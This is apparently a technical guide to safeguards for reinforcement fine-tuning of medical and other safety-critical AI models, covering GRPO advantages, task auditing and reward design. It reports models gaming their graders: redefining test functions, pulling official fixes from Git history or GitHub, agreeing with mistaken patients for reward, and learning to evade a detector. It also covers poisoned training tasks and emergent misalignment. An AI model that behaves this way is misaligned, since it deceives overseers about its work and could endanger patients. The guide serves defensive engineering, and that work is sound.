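# Safeguards for reinforcement fine-tuning of safety-critical AI systems

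## What reinforcement fine-tuning is and how it can make a model unsafe

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is further training of an already trained AI model. The model answers a set of tasks, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the older method, developers write correct answers and train the model to reproduce them. RFT doesn't require developers to write these answers and instead uses a programmable grader to score every candidate response, as OpenAI explains in its guide for customers.

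Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where an expert can judge an answer faster than write one, and medicine has many of those. Its reliance on scores also creates the safety problem, because the algorithm has access only to the score and not to what the developers wanted. When the two differ, training moves the model toward a higher score.

A system is safety-critical if its errors can injure or kill people. This includes software that recommends drug doses, steers cars or moves robot arms beside workers, but not a model that drafts marketing copy. Whether a system is safety-critical depends more on how it is used than on the model itself. For example, a language model that helps medical students study becomes safety-critical once patients act on what it tells them about chest pain.

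### The training loop

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built, for example, a training environment for an assistant that answers patients' questions, to study how training goes wrong. Their starting model (the model before RFT) was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that anyone can download. One step of training works as follows.

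1. The training program draws a task, here a patient's question. The questions in this environment are leading ones: the patient proposes a diagnosis, which is right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. Many projects also place a fixed instruction before every task, such as an order to reason step by step. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, named this instruction the prior prompt and found that changing it alone changes how the trained model behaves.
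2. The model answers the same question several times. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the answers differ. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning and actions, is a rollout. Wong and colleagues took 16 rollouts for each of 16 questions per step.
3. A grader gives every rollout a numerical reward. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. In the medical environment a rollout earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.
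4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The algorithm updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage become less so.

Then the loop starts again with the slightly altered model. Wong and colleagues ran it for 400 steps in the medical environment, with 256 rollouts per step, which produced 102,400 answers. No clinician will read them all, so only the grader judges most of them.

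### How one group of answers changes the model

Wong and colleagues computed the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, gives the formula in this form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ max(standard deviation of the group's rewards, δ)

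Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The small positive number δ prevents division by zero when all the rollouts have the same reward.

Suppose a patient with crushing chest pain asks whether it is just heartburn, and the physician's reference answer is that it may be a heart attack. To keep the arithmetic short, we use four rollouts instead of 16. Under the medical environment's reward rule, their mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415.

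| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heart attack | 1.0 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| Agrees that it is heartburn | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| Strained muscle | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Anxiety | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |

The standard deviation in these figures divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Some software divides by three, which shrinks the advantages to +1.31, +0.26 and −0.78 but doesn't change their signs. *OR Else* notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

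GRPO reinforces the correct answer most strongly, but it also gives a positive advantage to the heartburn answer, which could keep a patient at home during a heart attack. This happens because the advantage depends on how an answer scored relative to the others in its group, and two of those were worthless.

Harder questions make this worse. If no rollout finds the heart attack, the rewards might be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The heartburn answer now has an advantage of +1.73, a stronger push than the correct answer received in the first group. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a rollout in a group of four that alone earns a positive reward while the rest earn zero always gets +1.73, whether that reward is 1.0 or 0.1. Setting the reward for an unwanted behaviour at half the full mark therefore has no effect on questions the model cannot yet answer, which a designer may not realise.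 Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, leaves the division out. The size of the reward then matters again, and the lone heartburn answer would get +0.375, while a lone correct answer would get +0.75.

In a third case, all four rollouts agree with the patient. Every reward is then 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO does not discourage a bad habit when every rollout in the group shows it.

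*PrAg-PO* (2026) gives the full GRPO objective, which limits how much the model changes in two ways. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving the ratio outside a narrow range around 1, which keeps each update small. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's.

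The objective also assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If the heart-attack answer sounds overconfident and doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance, the update makes the diagnosis, the tone and the omission all more likely.

### Who can run it today

Until recently, the easiest way to run RFT was through a hosted service from OpenAI or Microsoft, where the customer supplies tasks and a grader and the company does the training. Both services are now closing down or narrowing.

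OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, as the only model that supports RFT. By OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost it on July 2, and nobody will be able to start a new job from January 6, 2027. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, which appears to have already left the remaining customers without a model that supports RFT.

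Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page lists two models: o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation only. Under the retirement schedule that Microsoft published in mid-2026, the base version of o4-mini retired on October 16, 2026, after which only existing customers could continue training it, until at least April 16, 2027. The base version of GPT-5 is due to retire on February 6, 2027. A new customer in December 2026 therefore needs an invitation to train GPT-5, which is due to retire about two months later.

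Anyone can still download a model with public weights and train it with open-source software. *PrAg-PO* names three widely used libraries, TRL, verl and slime. Wong and colleagues trained a public model this way and released their environments.

This shift affects which safeguards a team can use. For RFT, Microsoft's service adds four settings to those it offers for supervised fine-tuning: how often to evaluate the model, on how many samples, how much computing to use for exploration, and how much reasoning effort the model should use. None of these lets a customer set the strength of the KL penalty or remove a suspect rollout from the update, so the customer has to rely mainly on the tasks, the grader and tests of the result. A team that runs its own training can adjust everything, but it has no provider to catch settings it gets wrong or forgets to adjust.

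### Three kinds of drift

Drift is an unintended change in the model's behaviour caused by training. It happens in three ways, which need different remedies.

The model may exploit the grader, collecting the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and rammed other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

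Language models can also learn to earn reward without doing the intended task. In a coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, the model can pass by redefining the function meant to test its program. Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right layout, and some of their models learned to get the layout right rather than the answer. If a medical grader gave points for citing guidelines, a model trained on it might well invent citations.

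Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has become more serious since the boat race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces a progression from simple exploits through deliberate cheating to autonomous cyberattacks, and notes that training reinforces cheating that succeeds. The overview describes cheating that has grown more sophisticated, but it reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

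Drift can also occur when the grader works as written but rewards the wrong behavior. In the heartburn example, the rule gave 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Across all the questions, a model that always agrees earns 1.0 on the half where the patient is right and 0.5 on the half where the patient is wrong, so it averages 0.75 without any medical knowledge. A model that tried to diagnose honestly would need to be right nearly three times in four to match it.

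An unsafe habit may well be latent in the model before training begins, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues warn that RFT can amplify it. An update can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a rollout, but a tendency that appears in one answer out of 16 is enough to start with.

Wong and colleagues also count this flattery as reward hacking, because their definition covers any high reward earned without doing what humans intended. It is still useful to distinguish a loophole in the grader from a habit that the grader rewards by design, because they need different fixes. Developers can close a loophole by repairing the grader, but if the grader is working as designed, they have to reconsider what a good answer is.

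The remaining kind of drift affects behaviour that the reward never scored. A model that learns something bad in a narrow task can begin to deceive or cause harm in unrelated situations. This is called broad misalignment, or emergent misalignment in papers on how it arises. Wong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward hacking can cause it. A medical assistant could keep answering medical questions acceptably while its conduct deteriorated elsewhere, and a test made up of medical questions would not detect the change.

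A rising reward does not rule out any of these problems. Microsoft tells customers that reward should generally rise during a job, and that a marked divergence between reward on the training tasks and reward on a separate validation set may indicate reward hacking. This check probably catches less reward hacking than Microsoft's guidance suggests, because the same grader scores both sets. A loophole that raises reward on the training questions will usually raise it on the validation questions too, so the two metrics will rise together. Advice from Microsoft (2026) in April gives a better sign, which is that scores improve while the visible quality of the outputs gets worse, though someone has to read the outputs to notice this.

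### The four recommended safeguards

In May 2025, Taveekitworachai and colleagues recommended four safeguards for RFT, particularly for safety-critical and user-facing applications: prompt auditing, robust reward design, safe rollout filtering and post-training alignment. The recommendation is one sentence in the ethics note at the end of their paper. Their experiments trained models on mathematics problems to compare prior prompts, so the paper offers no evidence that any of the four safeguards works, alone or in combination. It does cite two earlier reports on reasoning models, from DeepSeek and ByteDance, as showing that established safety measures stay effective after RFT.

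The list is still a good place to start, because its items follow the training loop from the tasks that go in to the model that comes out. The ethics note leaves the terms undefined. A reasonable working interpretation is this:

| Safeguard | What it inspects | Drift it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt auditing | The prior prompt and the training tasks, before training | Unsafe habits that the wording invites; bad lessons from malicious or corrupted tasks |
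| Robust reward design | The grader and what it pays for | Exploitation of the grader; unsafe habits that score well |
| Safe rollout filtering | Individual rollouts, during training | Exploits and unsafe habits that the grader rewards anyway |
| Post-training alignment | The model's general conduct, after RFT | Misalignment that has spread beyond the task; leftover unsafe habits |

"Post-training" usually covers everything after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, including RFT. In this list, it makes most sense as a further round of training after RFT to restore or strengthen safe behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had a similar round. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, recounts that DeepSeek first trained the model's reasoning with rule-based rewards and later ran a second GRPO phase that added rewards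 for helpfulness and safety. Another model produced those added rewards, so DeepSeek-R1 could learn to exploit that grader during the corrective phase.

The four recommendations don't include a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point, which is the purpose of the KL penalty, or a test of the finished model before release. A team could therefore follow all four without knowing how its model behaves.

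Rollout filtering checks the practice answers a model produces during training, before any patient uses it, and determines what the model learns from them. Many companies instead filter a deployed model's outputs, for example with a classifier that blocks dangerous dosing advice. Such a filter checks each answer before it reaches the user but doesn't change the model. Wong and colleagues describe either dropping a flagged rollout, so that it has no influence on the update, or giving it a negative reward, so that the update discourages it.

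Filter errors also have different consequences in training and deployment. If an output filter misses a dangerous answer, one patient receives it, but if a rollout filter misses one that scored well, the update makes similar answers more likely for every later patient. A false alarm does less harm in training, where it usually wastes one practice answer among many thousands, than in deployment, where it withholds good advice from someone who asked for it. A model in training can also adapt to the filter. Wong and colleagues found that models learned to write answers that evaded the detector, which a deployed model with fixed weights cannot learn to do.

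## Auditing the prompts and tasks before training

Developers supply the starting material for every rollout: the prior prompt, a task, and often files and tools. A fault in this material can teach the model something harmful even when the training algorithm and rollout filter work as intended. The audit has to cover more than the wording of the prompts, because a wrong reference answer or a forgotten file also changes which rollouts earn the reward.

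| Material | Faults to look for |
|---|---|
| Prior prompt | Instructions that invite unsafe habits or describe how the grader works |
| Task text | Harmful requests, tampered items, missing information, hints about the grader |
| Reference answers | Errors, outdated advice, answers that the grader itself rejects |
| Files and tools | Copies of the answer, hidden tests, records from after the event, network access that leads to any of these |

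### The procedure

Most published experience is with coding agents (models that write and run software), but the same steps apply to medical or driving tasks.

1. Save a fixed copy of all the material and note where each item came from. Store a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and compare the hashes again on the day training starts. This reveals later tampering but not tampering by an earlier supplier, so items of unknown origin need a closer reading.
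2. Put together the complete prompts as the model will receive them. An order to always name one diagnosis may be harmless before a textbook question and dangerous before a question from someone who should call an ambulance.
3. Search the task text for harmful requests, and for wording that points to the grader, such as the location of a test file or a phrase that earns marks.
4. Run every reference answer through the grader, and let a strong model attempt each task several times.
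5. Give an agent the files, tools and network access that the model will have, and tell it to find the answer without solving the task.
6. Have a specialist in the subject decide whether to keep, repair or remove each suspect item, and record the reason.
7. Repeat the grader and cheating tests after every repair, because a repair can leave another fault in place.

Some harmful requests may be worth keeping in the task set. People will ask a medical assistant about lethal doses, and training may be a good place to practise a safe reply. An RFT task often has no written answer to check, so the auditor has to read the request together with the grading rule. A rule that rewards completeness, for example, would favour a full answer about lethal doses.

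Tampering is harder to spot because a single altered item can look normal. Patterns across items reveal more. If forty tasks share a rare phrase and all of their reference answers advise against treatment, someone may have planted them to train the model to associate the phrase with that advice.

Wording that points to the grader can also be deliberate. Some teams use inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits cheating during training, so an auditor should ask why such wording is there before deleting it.

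### Wrong answers and impossible tasks

Suppose the reference answer to the chest-pain question is heartburn, when the correct answer is heart attack, and the grader gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the model answers heart attack in 12 of 16 rollouts and heartburn in the other four, GRPO gives the heartburn answers an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58. The update makes the correct answer less likely, even though the model already gave it in most rollouts.

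An impossible task has no effect on training as long as every rollout fails. But if one rollout in a group of 16 cheats and gets the reward, its advantage is √15, or +3.87, the highest GRPO can give in a group that size. Impossible tasks therefore reinforce cheating more strongly than tasks that some rollouts solve honestly do.

Such tasks are common even in widely used collections. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of cooperating agents in 147 environments, many of which other groups had published. One collection, R2E-Gym, included tasks with no problem statement. In another, TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed.

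The grader and solving tests in step 4 catch much of this. If the grader rejects the reference answer, one of them is wrong. If a strong model never succeeds, the task may be impossible or merely hard. If its attempts give the same answer but that answer differs from the reference, a specialist should check the task. The reference may still be right, because models can share an error. Dropping every hard task would be a mistake, since the model learns from tasks it only sometimes solves. But the share of easier tasks may affect how well a monitor keeps working during training.

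### The prior prompt

The prior prompt deserves a separate review because it precedes every task. A bad sentence in it affects every rollout in the run, whereas a bad task affects only its own rollouts.

The main evidence that the wording of the prior prompt matters comes from an experiment by Taveekitworachai and colleagues. They trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on the same set of about 30,000 mathematics problems and gave each copy a different prior prompt. Four of the prompts contained instructions to reason step by step, plan first, write code, or recall relevant knowledge. The fifth contained an instruction to use examples, but no examples were included. All five runs used GRPO and the same other training settings.

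In all five runs the reward climbed steeply for about 20 steps, probably while the model learned the required layout, and then rose more slowly with fluctuations. Someone watching only these curves would have had little reason to expect five different models, but the models did differ:

| Model | Average score on five tests (%) | Score on GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
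|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.62 | 24.24 | 1,036 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 46.99 | 28.28 | 1,039 |
| Planning | 45.57 | 24.75 | 962 |
| Code | 46.62 | 25.25 | 919 |
| Recalling knowledge | 43.99 | 21.72 | 1,078 |
| Nonexistent examples | 47.60 | 30.81 | 774 |

The model trained with the knowledge prompt did worse on the science questions than the starting model. The model trained with the examples prompt did best on them and wrote the shortest answers. Style also changed, with the planning model writing numbered plans and then carrying them out.

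The wording of a prompt did not always have the expected effect. The model trained with the examples prompt invented examples less often than any of the other four models. The code model often reasoned in ordinary language, then added a code block with only a comment saying no code was needed. Testing a prompt on the starting model also didn't predict how it would perform after training. The knowledge prompt had the best average of the five before training and the worst afterward.

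In a smaller run with Qwen2.5-3B, the choice of prompt had a much larger effect. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training. It scored 28.4 percent after training with the reasoning prompt and zero after training with the planning prompt, when it had learned only the layout.

The wording of the prompts alone may not explain the differences in these results, because each prompt asked for differently labelled parts and so the layout half of the reward changed too. Chance could also account for some of the smaller gaps, because only one 7B model was trained with each prompt.

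More importantly for a safety-critical project, the study did not measure safety. It tested the models on mathematics, coding and science questions, but not on whether they still refused harmful requests or admitted uncertainty. The prior prompt is worth auditing because the results show that its effects can be large and may not appear in the reward curve, but the study did not establish which wordings are dangerous. It seems sensible to read the prompt for instructions that a model could follow too literally, then run a short trial with each candidate prompt and compare the resulting models on safety questions as well as on the task.

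### Leaked answers

A leaked answer is one that the model can find without solving the task. Bug-fixing tasks leak answers easily because they come from real software projects whose developers have already fixed the bug. The model receives the project as it was before the fix and earns a reward if its own fix passes a set of tests. But the project usually comes with a Git history, a record of saved versions of its files, which may include the developers' fix.

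*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes how its models exploited solutions left in their task environments during training and evaluation. On one task, a model used a Git command to display the official fix and then changed the same function. On another, it copied finished code from a folder left behind by an earlier build. The developers then removed the Git history that revealed fixes, the build files and other spare copies of the code, and protected the test files from changes.

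Many leaks come from the environment's own messages. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of their environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback, in extra data attached to a tool's result, or in error messages. In one environment, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. The team changed the feedback to report only correctness, scores and counts. Over the whole run, it merged 305 fixes of various kinds across 114 environment repositories.

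When the team closed one leak, agents often found another way to cheat. After the team removed the later Git history from the OpenSWE collection, agents in one audit downloaded the project or the official fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so training would have strongly reinforced the downloading. The team couldn't always switch off the network because some tasks require installing software. Instead, it blocked individual sites and addresses from outside the sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works in), so that the agent couldn't change the rules. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar measure that intercepts an agent's commands and blocks attempts to fetch existing solutions.

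*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports successful cheats on 409 (22 percent) of 1,860 tasks audited from five collections. The auditors asked three leading models to cheat but did not show them the grader's code. The figure therefore measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often a model would exploit them unprompted. The models found several different exploits on the same tasks, which is a good reason to repeat the search after each repair.

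*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the most thorough search for exploits before training. The developers cleaned the environments and then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. It found many new exploits that the cleaning had missed. They repeatedly repaired the environments and reran the agent until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of rollouts. That is a good result, but each training batch held about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1 percent would be 250 per batch, and the figure excludes cheats that the developers failed to detect.

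Despite this work, the environments Xiaomi later released seem to have contained many leaks. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) reports that two-thirds of the released MiMo-V2.6 environments had leaks in their Git logs. The post proposes an auditing service for Chinese AI companies and doesn't describe a count of its own. It links to an analysis of reward hacking in MiMo by Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, and the figure appears to come from that analysis.

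Zarov and colleagues found a lower share. The finished code was still on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, or about a fifth. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a Git log can also reveal a fix in other ways. They also don't show that Xiaomi's cleaning failed, since the released environments may differ from the ones in its main training run. Either figure is high enough that a team downloading these tasks should run its own check.

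Training environments that leak answers may also teach models a lasting habit of looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models new problems in an environment where no answer could leak. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems, looking first in the project's history and then in Git's internal files and the rest of the disk. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that did leak. That is plausible, but tests of finished models can't show where a habit came from.

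In medicine, the most likely leak is probably information from the future. Zarov and colleagues treat any data dated after the agent's first decision as a leak in their forecasting and trading tasks, and the same rule suits tasks built from patient records. A discharge summary, a later scan or a prescription written after the diagnosis can reveal the answer. A driving task has the same problem if its files include the recorded path of a pedestrian whose movements the model is meant to predict.

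Deleting files doesn't remove what the model remembers from its original training. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues' agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, although well-calibrated market odds implied they would win 57.5 percent. The model may have remembered some results. For an insurance task, the team altered historical storms so that the model could not recognise the season. Published medical case reports might need similar changes.

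The test tasks need the same check as the training tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that the models' performance fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked a website hosting many of the benchmarks.

### How many tasks to check

A training set is usually too large for people to read in full. Suppose that 200 tasks in a set of 30,000 are bad, and a reviewer reads 300 at random. The reviewer will find two bad tasks on average but may find none. The chance that a single random task is good is 29,800 ÷ 30,000, so the chance that all 300 are good is approximately

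(29,800 ÷ 30,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The reviewer misses all 200 bad tasks about 13 percent of the time. Reading about 680 tasks would reduce this to 1 percent. Finding one or two bad tasks shows that a problem exists but leaves nearly 200 others in the set.

A task set can also contain many bad tasks even when a sample contains none. By a common rule of thumb, finding no bad tasks among 300 gives 95 percent confidence only that the share of bad tasks is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent, which in this set could still mean nearly 300 bad tasks.

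An automated scan can check every task. Suppose a set of 30,000 tasks contains 200 bad ones. If the scan catches 90 percent of the bad tasks, it finds 180 and misses 20. With 16 rollouts per task, those 20 produce 320 rollouts in each pass through the training set. The scan will also flag some good tasks. If it flags 2 percent of them, reviewers get 596 good tasks along with the 180 bad ones, so fewer than one in four of the tasks they read is bad.

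The 20 missed tasks are unlikely to be random. A scan for violent language will not detect a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, so it could catch every violent task and miss all the dosing errors. Adding a different kind of scan would probably help more than running the same one twice.

Checking the scan with another random sample doesn't help much. If a reviewer reads 300 of the 29,224 unflagged tasks, the chance of missing all 20 bad ones is about 81 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read roughly 4,000. It takes less work to hide some known bad tasks in the set before the scan, count how many it catches, and remove them all before training. The reliability of the result depends on the planted tasks, so they should include each kind of fault the team worries about.

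Risk-ranked review sorts the tasks by how likely they are to cause harm, so that reviewers read the riskiest first. A simple ranking can put tasks about drug doses, children or emergencies at the top, along with those from unknown sources. If the top tasks are ten times as likely to be bad as the average task, a reviewer who reads 300 of them will find 20 bad ones, compared with two in a random sample of the same size.

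Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning data by risk in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They first recorded how a model's weights move when it trains on safe behaviour and when it trains on harmful material. They then calculated how each example alone would change the weights. An example's risk score is higher the more this change points in the harmful direction and the less it points in the safe one.

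The method can rank harmless-looking examples that toxicity filters let through. This is useful because ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety training. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples, its score on their safety measure fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. However, they tested supervised fine-tuning, and the method needs a written answer to score each example. To use it for RFT, a team would have to score answers from the starting model, which may differ from those it gives later in training.

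The three methods compare as follows for the set with 200 bad tasks. The figures for the scan and the ranking depend on the assumptions above.

| Method | Tasks people read | Bad tasks found | Bad tasks left | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 2 on average | 198 | Estimating how common faults are |
| Full automated scan | 776 | 180 | 20 | Removing known kinds of fault |
| Risk-ranked review | 300 | 20 | 180 | Spending specialists' time where errors would do most harm |

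A safety-critical project would reasonably use all three methods. It could start with a small random sample to learn what kinds of fault the set contains, then build scans for those faults, and have specialists read the tasks whose errors could injure someone. For the most dangerous categories, such as doses for infants, every task may need to be read.

The audit continues during training. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments beforehand but regarded the training run as the real test. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also rebuilt the work from the three best-scoring sessions in each environment to see what it actually did.

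### What fine-tuning services screen for

Companies that offer fine-tuning also screen the data that customers upload. In a customer complaint titled *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) described trying to fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejected the training file for violence. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but Azure rejected the cleaned file with the same error. The error message included the type of harm but not the offending lines. The data included scenes from films and television, which may well have been violent without being harmful to train on.

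Different thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. Cohen's script defined a very strict threshold but never applied it, so it removed only what the moderation tool flagged at its default setting. If Microsoft used a stricter setting, that could explain the second rejection.

An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, describes a similar case. OpenAI blocked the file even though the public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in it. According to the error message, the file either contained "too many examples" that broke the company's usage policies or attempted to create outputs that did. The first reason suggests that OpenAI judges a file partly by how many violations it contains. If so, a file with a few harmful items might pass.

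Both customers thought the service was wrong, but no one else appears to have examined their files, and two complaints are too few to tell how common false alarms are. A medical team should probably expect some, since ordinary clinical text describes stabbings, overdoses and abuse. If the team deletes everything that might have caused a rejection, the model will train on fewer emergencies. It would be better to split the file into parts, find out which part the service rejects, and have a clinician decide what to remove.

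A file that passes the service's check still needs an audit. The rejections were for harmful content, and a file without any can still contain wrong doses and leaked answers. Even a small amount of harmful content left in the file can matter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HarmRLVR* that a few dozen harmful prompts can be enough to undo a model's refusals. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

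## Designing and testing the reward

Clean tasks are of little use if the grader rewards wrong answers. The developers of a medical assistant want advice that leaves patients better off, but every grader measures something easier to check, and the model learns to score well on that instead.

### Four kinds of grader

Most projects use one of four kinds of grader, or a combination.

| Grader | What it can verify | How models game it |
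|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Whether an answer matches a reference, or a program passes its tests | Guessing the answer without sound reasoning; passing weak tests with wrong code |
| Learned reward model | How much an answer resembles those that people preferred | Copying the style of preferred answers without their substance |
| Written rubric with a model as judge | Whether an answer contains or avoids the listed things | Mentioning every item vaguely; padding; phrases that fool the judge |
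| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers to the same task is better | Appealing to the judge's tastes, such as length or confidence |

When answers are short, exact checks are the hardest to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, found that programs that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. Many of these rejections were caused by differences in notation or formatting. Software tests instead err by accepting wrong answers. On 28.5 percent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests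 but was known to be wrong.

A learned reward model is trained on people's rankings of answers and predicts how they would rank new ones. It can judge qualities that no program can check, such as tone, but it also picks up the raters' mistakes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people elsewhere. Some reward models score each step of the reasoning, and these can also favour style. Gupta and Joshi report that when one group trained a model against such a grader and then rephrased the answers, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared.

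A language model acting as judge can assess almost anything its instructions describe, but simple tricks can fool it. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, accepted responses as correct about 81 percent of the time on average when they contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became only the words "Thought Process:". Other tricks look more like ordinary writing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding.

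### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A grader's overall accuracy says little about how safe it is to train against. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from those that follow a pattern in the answer. For random errors, the strength of the learning signal is approximately

J = 1 − (share of bad answers it rewards) − (share of good answers it rejects)

Suppose a grader rewards 10 percent of bad answers and rejects 20 percent of good ones. Good answers then earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so J is 0.7 and the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

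Systematic grader errors can do far more damage than random ones, because the model can learn to trigger them. When a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy after training fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean grader. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over answering properly. A grader wrong on 2 percent of answers can therefore be more dangerous than one wrong on 20 percent, if the 2 percent share a feature that the model can reproduce at will.

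### Working through the medical chat reward

In Wong and colleagues' medical chat environment, the model earns 1.0 for matching the physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Always agreeing with the patient earns 0.75 on average, so diagnosing independently earns more only when the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. The threshold is a little lower if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the patient, because those answers also earn 0.5. It would be 67 percent if the model's wrong answers always matched the patient's when the patient was wrong.

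The starting model was well below either figure, answering about 25 percent of the standard training questions correctly and 56 percent of an easier set. A model that was always right would have earned a reward of 1.0, but agreeing was much easier to learn.

The same reward can favour a dangerous answer to a single question. Suppose the model estimates a 60 percent chance that the chest pain is a heart attack and a 40 percent chance that it is heartburn, as the patient suggests. Answering "heart attack" earns 0.60 on average. Answering "heartburn" earns 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The reward favours the less likely diagnosis, which would also do far more harm if wrong. Without the 0.5, "heartburn" earns only 0.40, so the reward favours "heart attack".

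The next table compares the average rewards across all questions, assuming that the model's own mistakes never match the patient's.

| Strategy | 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient | 0 for it | −1.0 for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Diagnose independently, 25% accurate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Diagnose independently, 56% accurate | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Removing the 0.5 lowers the break-even point from 75 to 50 percent. Diagnosing then earns more reward than agreeing on the easier set, but on the standard set agreeing still earns twice as much.

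GRPO makes the remaining problem worse on questions that the model can't solve by itself. When the patient is right, the answers that agree earn 1.0 and GRPO reinforces them. When the patient is wrong, every answer scores zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Repeated training on such questions therefore teaches the model to agree with the patient.

A team could fix this by making the patient right less often in the training tasks, or by giving a negative reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient. If that reward is −1.0, always agreeing and always giving some other wrong answer both earn zero on average. A larger penalty would make it worthwhile to contradict patients whether or not they were right.

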